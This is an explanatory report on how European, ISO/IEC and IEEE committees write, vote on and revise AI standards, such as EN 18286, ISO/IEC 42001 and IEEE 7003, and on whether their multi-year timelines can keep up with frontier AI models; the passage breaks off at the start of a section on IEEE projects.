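# Consensus standards and the pace of frontier AI models

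## What a consensus standard is and what AI law uses it for

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, describing or managing something, so that people who don't know each other can rely on the same rules. Standards set the size of office paper and the thread of screws, and for some years committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence too. Most of these committees work by consensus, which takes time. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a draft. The first of these standards, EN 18286, gained legal effect forty-one months later, in October 2026. (The dates come from the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) and the Digital Policy Alert database.)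 In that time developers released many new frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at their release. Whether standards that take this long to write can still fit the technology depends on what they contain and how the law uses them.

### Consensus, and why it takes time

Standards bodies define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". This definition appears in *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of Croatia's national standards institute, HZN. An AI developer's internal safety policy does not qualify, because only one company agreed to it. A regulation does not qualify either, because a public authority adopts it on its own power, whether or not everyone concerned agrees. A standard is not binding by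 itself, but it gains legal force when a contract or a law refers to it.

Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points. It does not require unanimity, so a text can pass even if a country opposes it. But a committee cannot simply outvote a serious objection. It has to try to resolve the objection, then persuade everyone who accepted the old wording to accept the new one. An expert who accepts a compromise in a meeting may also have to defend it to a national committee or an employer. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission would like to cut that to four.

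Part of the delay comes from what standards are supposed to contain. ISO (1976), the International Organization for Standardization, defined a standard as a document based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", and HZN's glossary keeps the phrase as a recommendation. A committee writing a standard for screw threads can wait for results to settle, but methods for evaluating AI models are still changing, so a committee writing about them must either wait or publish something provisional.

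### Who writes standards

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write international standards. Their members are national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, which send experts to the committees. CEN and CENELEC do the same at European level. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has members from industry, academia and civil society, who apply through their national bodies, according to the European Commission's public guidance on AI Act standards.

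Individual experts do much of the work on standards. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for EN 18286, lists Christian Grafenauer from Germany as convenor, the person who leads a working group. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that funds this kind of participation, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts.

Four organisations represent groups that could not easily afford to take part themselves: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. The European Commission described their role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The EU funds all four. Their average yearly grants for all standards work, not just AI, range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for SBS. In JTC 21, SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management,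 while ECOS mostly observes.

Whether this makes the committee balanced is disputed. The Ombudsman had asked for the reply after Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. But the survey results are on a platform closed to the public. The platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. "Independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and a head count does not show who has time to attend every meeting. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, but the announcement that followed, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development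 of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), included a request for more openness.

### What the procedure buys

Governments put up with the slowness partly because they lack the expertise in house. The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with strong technical skills and industry experience. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude any company that provides AI systems. The point about expertise is fair, but it also confirms the critics' concern that companies help write the rules by which authorities will later judge them.

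Consensus gives a text some legitimacy, because the people who must live with it, or their representatives, had a chance to object. The draft also goes out for public comment before adoption. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressing for clear requirements that protect consumers. This offers little reassurance to people who have never heard of the committee, and its working documents stay confidential.

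Acceptance in other countries is the benefit of a consensus standard that a single government would find hardest to produce alone. A World Trade Organization agreement gives international standards a special status in trade. ISO/IEC (2026), the rulebook that the two bodies share, lists the six principles that determine whether a standard counts as international, among them transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. A text that a few companies drew up quickly among themselves would not meet these principles. ISO aims for worldwide consensus, and its procedures provide for partnerships between member bodies so that developing countries can take part. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) gives a European example of acceptance across borders. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its national body published EN 18286 as a British Standard,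 so a British company that sells in the EU can work from the same text as a German one.

### Four kinds of standard

A terminology standard defines the terms used in a field, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for artificial intelligence with terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". A mismatch in definitions can make an otherwise sound standard useless for a given law. When the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, it found "foundational differences" in how that standard and the AI Act define risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which a company assesses against its own objectives. In the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, so a company could manage risks to its objectives well while neglecting the risk of harm.

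ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are management-system standards, which set out how an organisation must run its processes, not how a product must perform. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 covers defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations of any sector that provide AI systems. An auditor applying such a standard can check whether a provider has a procedure for monitoring its system after sale, without measuring how often the system is wrong.

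A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, describes how to use formal methods, a family of mathematical proof techniques, to assess a neural network's robustness, such as whether its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. It does not specify how much robustness is enough.

That is left to a performance requirement, which sets a level the product must reach. The Commission has requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. An accuracy specification becomes a performance requirement once it contains a threshold, such as a maximum share of qualified applicants that a hiring system may wrongly reject. The threshold is of little use without a test method, because two laboratories that count errors differently can reach different verdicts on the same system. HZN's glossary therefore advises that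 a technical specification should indicate, where appropriate, how to determine whether a product meets it.

Under the checklist the Commission uses to judge standards for EU laws, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it, and tests should be reproducible. Yet the first AI Act standard to take effect is a management-system standard, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Of the four kinds of standard, management-system standards have text with the least connection to any particular model.

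### Goals in the law, methods in the standard

Since 1985, much EU product legislation has followed the New Approach, in which the law sets only "essential requirements" and standards supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This publication, known as citation, gives the standard legal effect. Anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity.

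The AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to run a quality management system. The Act lists what that system must include but leaves the details open. If the company follows EN 18286, it is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to prove the failing. The standard is voluntary, so the company may use its own method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the Act. The presumption extends only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission repeated in its 2025 request for AI standards. Following EN 18286 therefore does not help establish that the ranking software is accurate. An annex to each cited standard shows these limits by mapping the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

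The Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw a citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. Citation also changes a standard's legal status. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after citation, so drafts and minutes can stay closed while the committee is at work, when outsiders would most want to read them.

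### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. An AI system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as dangerous to health, safety or rights, as it does for hiring and credit scoring, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini or Mistral's models, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The applicant-ranking software might run on one of these models, in which case the model's developer has one set of duties and the company that sells the software has another.

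The standards that CEN and CENELEC are now writing for the AI Act concern high-risk systems. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note. Providers of those models can follow a code of practice, a voluntary document drawn up under the Act that sets out how they can meet their duties. This code is not a standard, although standards bodies use the term "code of practice" for documents that recommend procedures and may be standards. Following the Act's code brings no presumption of conformity.

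So none of the standards the Commission has requested sets rules for a frontier model as such. New models affect these standards indirectly, through the products built on those models. When the software company replaces its product's model with a newer one, the product is still a high-risk system and the same standards apply, but its error rate and the ways it fails may be quite different.

### Three intervals

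How standards compare with models in pace depends on which interval is measured. Drafting time runs from approval of a standards project to publication, revision time from publication to the next amended or revised text, and recognition time from publication to acceptance by a law or regulator. The forty-one months between the Commission's request and the legal effect of EN 18286 match none of these, because they run from a political order to a legal decision.

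The intervals should be kept apart because they cause different problems and different people control them. Slow drafting can leave a standard out of date on the day it appears, and slow revision keeps it that way. The committee and the bodies that vote on its work control both. The regulator controls recognition, and a delay there leaves a usable standard without legal force. Recognition of EN 18286 took only about three months. In its July 2026 announcement, BSI already credited the standard with a presumption of conformity, which it gained only in October. Recognition may also never come. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirement, so a company that follows it fully gains no presumption of conformity under that law.

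## How ISO and IEC write and revise a standard, with ISO/IEC 42001 as the case

Committees control most of the time it takes to write and revise a standard, and the committee for international AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, ISO and IEC's joint technical committee for information technology. National bodies join SC 42 either as participating members, which vote and contribute to the work, or as observers. In October 2023 it had 37 participating members and 23 observers, with 20 documents published and another 39 in progress, according to *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* by its chair, Diab (2023). By July 2026 it had 44 published documents and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

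ISO and IEC committees work under a shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. Until recently it came with separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. A single edition now replaces them all. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, a letter from ISO to its committees, announced that this edition would take effect on 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, came out in 2023 and so went through its votes under the earlier rules. Under the 2026 Directives from ISO/IEC, a new standard passes through these stages:

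| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary item (optional) | Experts study a subject | Committee decision | Lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start a project | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with enough named experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Consensus among the experts | No fixed period |
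| Committee draft (can be skipped) | National bodies comment | Chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | Same as enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

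### From an idea to a working draft

A preliminary item suits subjects that aren't ready for a standard, such as emerging technologies, because it commits nobody to a date. SC 42 uses it often. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record six new ones from one week in April, including one on the reliability of AI systems. Six months later the committee decided to hold a proposal ballot on a reliability document, over objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). In June 2026 the committee's work programme on ISO's website showed that experts were still studying a working draft. National bodies had yet to comment on a committee draft, 26 months after the April meeting.

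Any national body can propose a standard, as can the committee's secretariat and some partner organisations. The proposer justifies the project on a form, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. A vote against the proposal counts only if the country gives a reason. For a project to go ahead in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries that approve it must also name experts to do the work. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the committee can hold another four-week ballot to find them.

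The project leader and the experts then write the working draft. National bodies don't vote on it, and it has no deadline of its own. The experts work on it until they agree, within the project's overall time limit.

### Comments and votes

National bodies do most of their arguing about content at the committee-draft stage. They send comments, the committee has to respond to all of them, and it circulates another draft if the disagreements are serious. The chair and the rest of the leadership decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, and the objectors can appeal. If the experts already agree, the chair can skip this stage and go straight to the enquiry stage.

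The enquiry is the first vote on the full text, and every national body can vote, including those outside SC 42. A draft that meets the two-thirds rule still fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If SC 42's 37 participating members all voted and nobody else did, the draft would pass with nine votes against but fail with ten, even though the other 27 had voted in favour. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against without technical comments.

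A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the new text needs another vote, either the six-week final vote or a second enquiry of eight weeks. When a draft fails, the committee can revise it and try again, return it to the committee stage, turn it into a technical specification (a lighter type of document) or cancel the project.

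Nobody can change the technical content once the final vote begins. ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next review, which may be years away.

### The 36-month limit

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the enquiry within 30 months of entering the work programme, or the final-vote stage within 36 months. The committee's secretary can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and time spent comparing tests between laboratories doesn't count.

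The limit applies to the start of the final stage. After that, ISO and IEC have up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, the vote lasts six weeks, and publication may take another six. A standard can therefore appear almost three and a half years after the project is approved, or almost four and a half with the extension, without breaking any rule.

Voting takes up little of this time. With one committee draft and one enquiry, national bodies have 20 weeks to comment and vote before the final stage. Secretariats may use up to 36 more weeks to compile comments and prepare texts. That leaves about 100 of the 156 weeks for writing and settling disagreements, so shortening the ballots would not make much difference. A planning chart that ISO issued under the earlier rules has a similar pattern. Its 24-month and 36-month tracks both allow about a year from the enquiry draft to publication,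 and the longer track's extra year goes entirely to preparing that draft.

SC 42 has tended to use the longer period. At its two meetings in 2024 it moved seven projects to a 36-month timeframe. One of them, on verifying and validating AI systems, was due out in July 2025 under the April resolutions. In October the committee backed a nine-month extension and a new date of July 2026. By late June 2026 the document was still waiting for a vote on a second version of its final draft.

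The Directives require a committee to cancel a project, or turn it into another type of document, if it will finish so late that companies adopt something else. But the people running the project judge whether that is the case, and they may be reluctant to abandon years of work.

### How a published standard changes

Each standard now carries a stability date, which is a year, and users can expect the text to stay the same until the end of that year. For a first edition, the date is at most five years away. Before then, the committee reviews the standard and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. If it confirms the standard, it can set the next date up to 12 years ahead. There is no limit on how many times it can do this.

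A 12-year review interval would be very long for AI. The committee can choose a shorter one, since the Directives ask it to consider how mature the subject is, and it can start a revision at any time. But after the first five years, the rules don't require frequent reviews, even in fast-changing fields.

A committee can decide to start a revision without a proposal ballot. The revision then goes through the same drafting and voting as a new standard. An amendment also follows these steps, but it changes only part of the text, and national bodies can't reopen the rest. ISO and IEC allow at most two amendments to a document, so a committee that wants a third has to publish a new edition instead.

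There are quicker procedures, but none can update a requirement. The Directives allow a correction only for an error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, not for information that has gone out of date. A clarification answers a user's question, normally within four weeks, but can't change the text. If a document will need frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency, a separate body that handles updates, but it has to ask early, before the document is published.

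### The history of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. According to its scope statement (ISO/IEC, 2023), an organisation must establish, run, maintain and continually improve an AI management system. ISO/IEC describes the 51-page standard to buyers as a structured way to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. One annex lists objectives, such as privacy, safety and robustness, and sources of risk, such as how far a system is automated. Another explains how to combine the AI management system with others that the organisation already runs. Both annexes appear in the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

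The project began on 26 August 2020, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an entry on the British website AI Standards Hub. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020), dated less than two weeks later, lists it among the committee's new projects. The enquiry draft followed on 9 November 2022, and people in the United Kingdom could comment until 2 January 2023. The final vote on the text (ISO/IEC, 2023) ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023, which is two weeks longer than the current rules allow. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

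Drafting therefore took just under 40 months. The enquiry draft appeared after more than 26 months, the final vote opened 11 months after that, and the vote and publication took less than three months. The final vote started a little over 37 months into the project, so under the current rules the committee would have been very close to the limit and might have needed the extension.

Other countries and regions then adopted the same text at different speeds. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), came out in July 2024. The draft European edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), was open for public comment in Lithuania from 28 November 2025 to 25 January 2026. The final version, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), dates from 18 March 2026, 27 months after the original. Complying with it still gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act's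 quality-management requirement.

As of 22 June 2026, two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, SC 42's work programme listed no revision of it. Under the five-year rule, its first review is due by the end of 2028. If the committee started a revision only then, and the revision took as long as the original, the new edition would appear in 2032, more than eight years after the first. The committee could start sooner, as it did with ISO/IEC 25059, its quality model for AI systems. It planned a ballot on revising that standard in October 2023, and the revised text had been through its enquiry by June 2026.

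### The documents that support ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can have an outside body audit their AI management system and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for these certification bodies. It passed its enquiry stage on 17 October 2024, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and was published in 2025, more than a year after ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, certification bodies had only ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems, which has no requirements specific to AI.

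ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, had also been published by June 2026. ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice, had only just entered the work programme. According to ISO, the guide will also cover the skills that people working on AI management systems need. Companies that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 when it appeared have had to work without this guide. In April 2024 the committee also approved a proposal for a handbook for small and medium-sized businesses.

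### Adding generative AI to the terminology standard

ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard for AI, came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did not define a large language model or a prompt. The omission also affects ISO/IEC 42001, which cites ISO/IEC 22989. In October 2023 SC 42 decided to add generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content such as text or images, through parallel amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning.

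In April 2024 the committee gave Amendment 1 a timeframe of 36 months and set publication for 26 October 2026, so the project began on 26 October 2023. The voting dates come from the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated. The start date of Amendment 2 comes from *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2*, a record from DIN, Germany's national standards body.

| Date | Event | Months since Amendment 1 began |
|---|---|---|
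| 26 October 2023 | Amendment 1 begins | 0 |
| 25 August 2025 | Enquiry vote opens | 22 |
| 26 October 2025 | Amendment 2 begins | 24 |
| 17 November 2025 | Enquiry vote closes | 25 |
| 22 June 2026 | Amendment 1 still at the enquiry stage | 32 |
| 26 October 2026 | Committee's target for publication | 36 |
| 17 March 2027 | Forecast for the European edition | 41 |

At first the amendment ran ahead of schedule. The committee had planned to circulate a committee draft in October 2025, but by then the enquiry vote was already open. According to the ISO/IEC project record, voting had closed by 18 November 2025, but seven months later the amendment had moved no further. The current Directives allow 16 weeks after an enquiry to prepare the final text. Those rules were not yet in force at the time, but they suggest what ISO and IEC consider a reasonable period.

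If the forecast for the European edition is right, the revision of ISO/IEC 22989 will take 56 months, from July 2022 to March 2027. The committee took the first 15 months to decide on an amendment and start work. The remaining 41 months are about as long as it took to write all of ISO/IEC 42001, although the European version of the amendment draft is only 12 pages long.

The draft defines terms that developers had used for years, including transformer, token and diffusion model. It defines a foundation model as one that can be "readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", which is close to the AI Act's concept of a general-purpose AI model. It defines a large language model as having "a large number of parameters", the numerical values a model learns in training, but does not specify a number. The draft also explains retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents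 and gives them to the model with the user's question. It describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. SC 42 has backed a request to make the amendment available free of charge.

Amendment 2 began while countries were still voting on Amendment 1. The Directives permit this overlap once the earlier project reaches the enquiry stage. DIN's record gives no subject for Amendment 2. Potter, who writes a newsletter on archives and AI, links the revisions of ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 to the meaning of "agentic AI", systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Amendment 2 may deal with this term, but the newsletter doesn't mention the amendment by name. A second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 entered the programme a day after this one, on 27 October 2025, according to its ISO/IEC record.

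ISO/IEC 22989 will reach the maximum of two amendments, and any further change will require a new edition. Its regular review is due in 2027, and SC 42 planned for its experts to look through the standard 18 months earlier. They may therefore start within months of the first amendment's publication, or even before it.

### The documents closest to frontier models

SC 42 is also working on documents that deal more directly with what frontier models do. In June 2026 most of these were at an early stage, including two newly registered projects in a series on testing AI. TS 42119-7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. TS 42119-8 covers assessing the quality of systems that generate text in response to prompts. The general overview of the series is already published.

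TS 25568, which gives guidance on the risks of generative AI systems, had got further. The ISO/IEC record shows that its proposal ballot opened on 30 October 2024. About 20 months later, the committee was consulting national bodies on a draft. In the proposal form, ISO's *New Work Item Proposal*, the proposers argued that existing standards were insufficient because, for example, prompts give attackers new ways into a system and generated content may infringe copyright. They also said that no standard defined who is responsible for which risk. A company that builds a product on another company's model can't control how that model was trained, and the proposers warned against making anyone responsible for stages where they can't control the risk.

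These three documents are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development and which don't need a full enquiry. A fourth project, ISO/IEC 25590, would become a full standard, with guidance on the quality of the output of generative AI applications. When SC 42 decided in October 2024 to put it to a proposal ballot, Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and four more countries abstained. The ballot went ahead anyway, and by June 2026 the project was on the work programme at its first stage. More general standards on human oversight of AI systems and on logging (the automatic recording of events while a system runs) were closer to completion, with both at the final-vote stage.

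## How IEEE writes and revises a standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and countries don't vote on its standards as they do at ISO and IEC. Individuals and organisations take part directly in the work of its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), without needing a national body to send them.

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* define two methods, and each project follows one of them. Under the individual method, people act on their own qualifications and experience, regardless of their employer, and can join a working group without paying a membership fee. Under the entity method, the members are companies, universities, government agencies and other organisations, whose representatives may vote as their employers instruct. An organisation must join IEEE SA before it can vote, and an entity project needs at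 least three voting members.

Participants must disclose who employs them and who pays for their time. The minutes of each meeting list these affiliations, unlike the membership list of JTC 21. If one company dominates an IEEE project, the usual remedy is to count all its people's votes as one.

IEEE SA defines consensus much as ISO does, but interest groups such as producers and users take the place of countries.

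### From project request to publication

A project begins with a project authorisation request (PAR), a form that sets out the title and scope of the proposed standard. A group can meet for six months before it has to submit one, or for a year if its supervising committee agrees. IEEE SA's New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews the request, and the Standards Board, which meets every quarter, decides on it. SC 42, by contrast, needs a ballot of its member countries to approve a new project.

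The working group then writes the draft in meetings that are open to anyone interested. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets no fixed stages for this work and no deadline other than the life of the project.

When the draft is ready, IEEE SA invites people to join a balloting group. The invitation stays open for at least 15 days, and anyone who is an IEEE SA member or pays a fee can join. Voters declare an interest category, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. A group of individuals should have at least ten members.

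The first vote lasts at least 30 days. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and IEEE SA can keep the vote open for up to 60 more days to reach that figure. The vote is invalid if 30% or more of the returned ballots are abstentions. Of the remaining votes, at least 75% must be in favour, and a vote against counts only if it comes with comments. If 30 members of a 40-person group return ballots and six of them abstain, a draft could pass with 18 votes in favour.

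Anyone outside the group can comment but not vote during a public review that lasts 60 days from the start of the ballot. The working group must answer every comment and try to resolve the objections behind each vote against the draft. If it makes a substantive change, it sends the draft back to the voters in a recirculation ballot of at least ten days. The voters also receive each unresolved objection, with the objector's name and the working group's reply, and can change their votes.

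Once a draft has 75% approval, voters can comment only on the parts that have changed, the parts those changes affect, and objections that are still open. When no more repeat ballots, called recirculations, are needed, the draft can go forward even if some objectors remain unconvinced, because IEEE believes it has "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly. A review committee checks that the working group followed the procedure, and the Standards Board then approves the standard if at least 75% of the members present vote for it.

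The fixed periods add up to only a little over four months, counting the invitation, the public review, one recirculation and the usual 40-day submission deadline before a board meeting.

### Extensions and expiry

A PAR lasts four years, but IEEE often sets the expiry date at the end of a calendar year, which gives a project a little longer. The request for P7009, IEEE SA's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), gained approval in June 2017 and ran until the end of 2021. (The letter P marks a project that IEEE has not yet published as a standard.)

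If the work isn't finished by then, the supervising committee can ask for an extension of one or more years, and the manual doesn't limit the number of requests. If the committee doesn't ask, IEEE SA can withdraw the project. ISO has a stricter limit on late projects.

Extensions at IEEE can be close to a formality. In September 2025, NesCom handled 32 of them in a single motion because no member had objected, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025). One was for P7015, a standard on data and AI literacy. *22-Sep_2021 IEEE-SA NesCom Recommendations* (Jeong and Nam, 2021) listed P7015 among the new projects for September 2021, with a deadline of December 2025.

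A published standard has a nominal life of ten years. According to the section on reviews in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the board considers moving a standard to inactive status at the start of the calendar year after its tenth anniversary. The standard stays active until the board decides. An inactive standard remains available only as a historical reference. According to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*, amendments don't restart the ten years, so only a full revision keeps a standard active.

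A committee should revise a standard earlier if any of its content becomes obsolete or incorrect, but the manual sets no date for checking whether it has. ISO standards are due for a first review within five years. IEEE standards that are also American National Standards face a similar five-year limit, though their committees can ask for more time. A revision goes through the same procedure as a new standard, and people can object to any part of the text. In the meantime, IEEE does not give users official interpretations of unclear clauses.

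IEEE also has trial-use standards, which expire after three years. It offers them for technologies so new that the basic concepts are still developing, a description that would fit much of AI. A trial-use standard still needs the full ballot, so it takes no less time to approve, but an outdated text can't stay in force for a decade. Making the standard permanent requires a new PAR and another ballot, which can't start until the comment period on the trial version has closed.

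### The 7000 series

IEEE's best-known AI standards are the 7000 series on ethical design. They grew out of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that began in April 2016, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a news item from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham.

The first of them, IEEE 7000, describes how to trace ethical values through a system's design, from concept to requirements (IEEE SA, 2021). *IEEE 7001-2021* (IEEE SA, 2022) sets out measurable levels of transparency that assessors can test. *IEEE Std 7002* (IEEE SA, 2022) has procedures and checklists that organisations can use to assess their own privacy practices. *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE SA, 2024) covers mechanisms that keep a system safe when it fails. IEEE offers the first three, and the standard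 on algorithmic bias, as free downloads.

| Standard | Subject | Authorised | Approved | Published | Drafting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical values in design | 30 June 2016 | 16 June 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 63 months |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | 7 December 2016 | 8 December 2021 | 4 March 2022 | 63 months |
| IEEE 7002 | Data privacy | 7 December 2016 | 9 February 2022 | 19 April 2022 | 64 months |
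| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | 17 February 2017 | 11 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 95 months |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 June 2017 | 20 May 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 85 months |

All five standards took more than four years. The quickest took almost two years longer than ISO/IEC 42001. Each was published within about three months of the board's approval, so nearly all the time went into drafting and balloting. Other IEEE projects may well move faster, because these standards are about values, which people may find harder to agree on than a data format.

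The series also has a standard on human well-being, 7010, and one on emulated empathy, 7014, which IEEE SA approved in May 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024). The group behind 7009 started a follow-on project, P7009.1, in November 2024, four months after publishing the original standard (IEEE SA, 2024).

### Eight years on algorithmic bias

The project that became IEEE 7003 dates from 17 February 2017, according to AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2024). That April, UnBias' *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) announced Ansgar Koene, then a researcher at Nottingham, as chair of the working group. Under the original scope, which StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry reproduces, the standard would help developers "certify" how they had worked to eliminate negative bias, for instance against people of a particular race or gender.

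Progress on P7003 was slow. In November 2018, 21 months in, the group was planning face-to-face meetings to work through its draft outline (IEEE P7003 Working Group, *P7003 Draft Minutes*, 2018). In September 2021 it had a two-year extension, to the end of 2023, but only 13 people came to the monthly call, too few for a quorum. The group's notes list nine sections of the standard, none of which had reported progress in August (IEEE P7003 Working Group, 2021).

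According to the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2022), the section on legal frameworks was "basically complete" by June 2022, but nobody seemed sure whether a team was working on the section on understanding bias. Five months later, some of the regulations described in the legal section needed updating, and the part on India's data protection act had to be removed. The section on human factors still needed someone to take it over and rewrite it.

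The same meeting, held in November 2022 shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, changed the scope. The IEEE P7003 Working Group (2022) removed the reference to certification, on the grounds that it is not a goal of standards, and chose not to define bias in the scope, to avoid limiting how people could use the standard. Of the fourteen people who attended, six gave their affiliation as independent, and the others came from universities and companies, none of which developed frontier models.

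The group had been at work for more than six years by 21 September 2023, the authorisation date on the page for the finished standard, IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025). That date probably marks the board's approval of the new scope, so counting from it would understate the drafting time at 16 months. The draft later went to ballot, and in mid-2024 a forum post signed mu described P7003 as being in its comment-response period. The board approved the standard that December.

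Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, in June 2017, four months after the project started. Google announced Gemini 2.0 on the day IEEE approved the standard in December 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, four days before IEEE published the standard.

The published text has survived this better than its history might suggest, because it deals mainly with process. The IEEE P7003 Working Group describes it as built around a "bias profile", in which developers consider both the bias they intend and the bias they want to reduce over the life of a system. This profile doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. But the standard also has guidelines on setting the "application boundaries" for which an algorithm has been designed and validated, a phrase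 from the 2017 scope. Setting these boundaries is fairly easy for software that ranks job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, so the company that builds a product on the model would have to set them.

IEEE's page lists no active project for the working group, so there is no sign of a revision. Under the ten-year rule, the board will first consider moving IEEE 7003 to inactive status at the start of 2035.

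### Projects on language models and agents

IEEE was quick to open projects on large models. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, IEEE SA (2023) authorised P3378, on evaluating large deep-learning models, and P7018, on the security and trustworthiness of generative pretrained models. SC 42 began adding generative AI to its terminology standard four months later. In December 2023, IEEE SA (2023) added P3426, on defining and measuring the capabilities of foundation models, and P3428, on language-model agents for education. P3462, a recommended practice on child safety in generative models, followed in March 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024).

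The projects of 2025 and 2026 include several on narrower uses of AI:

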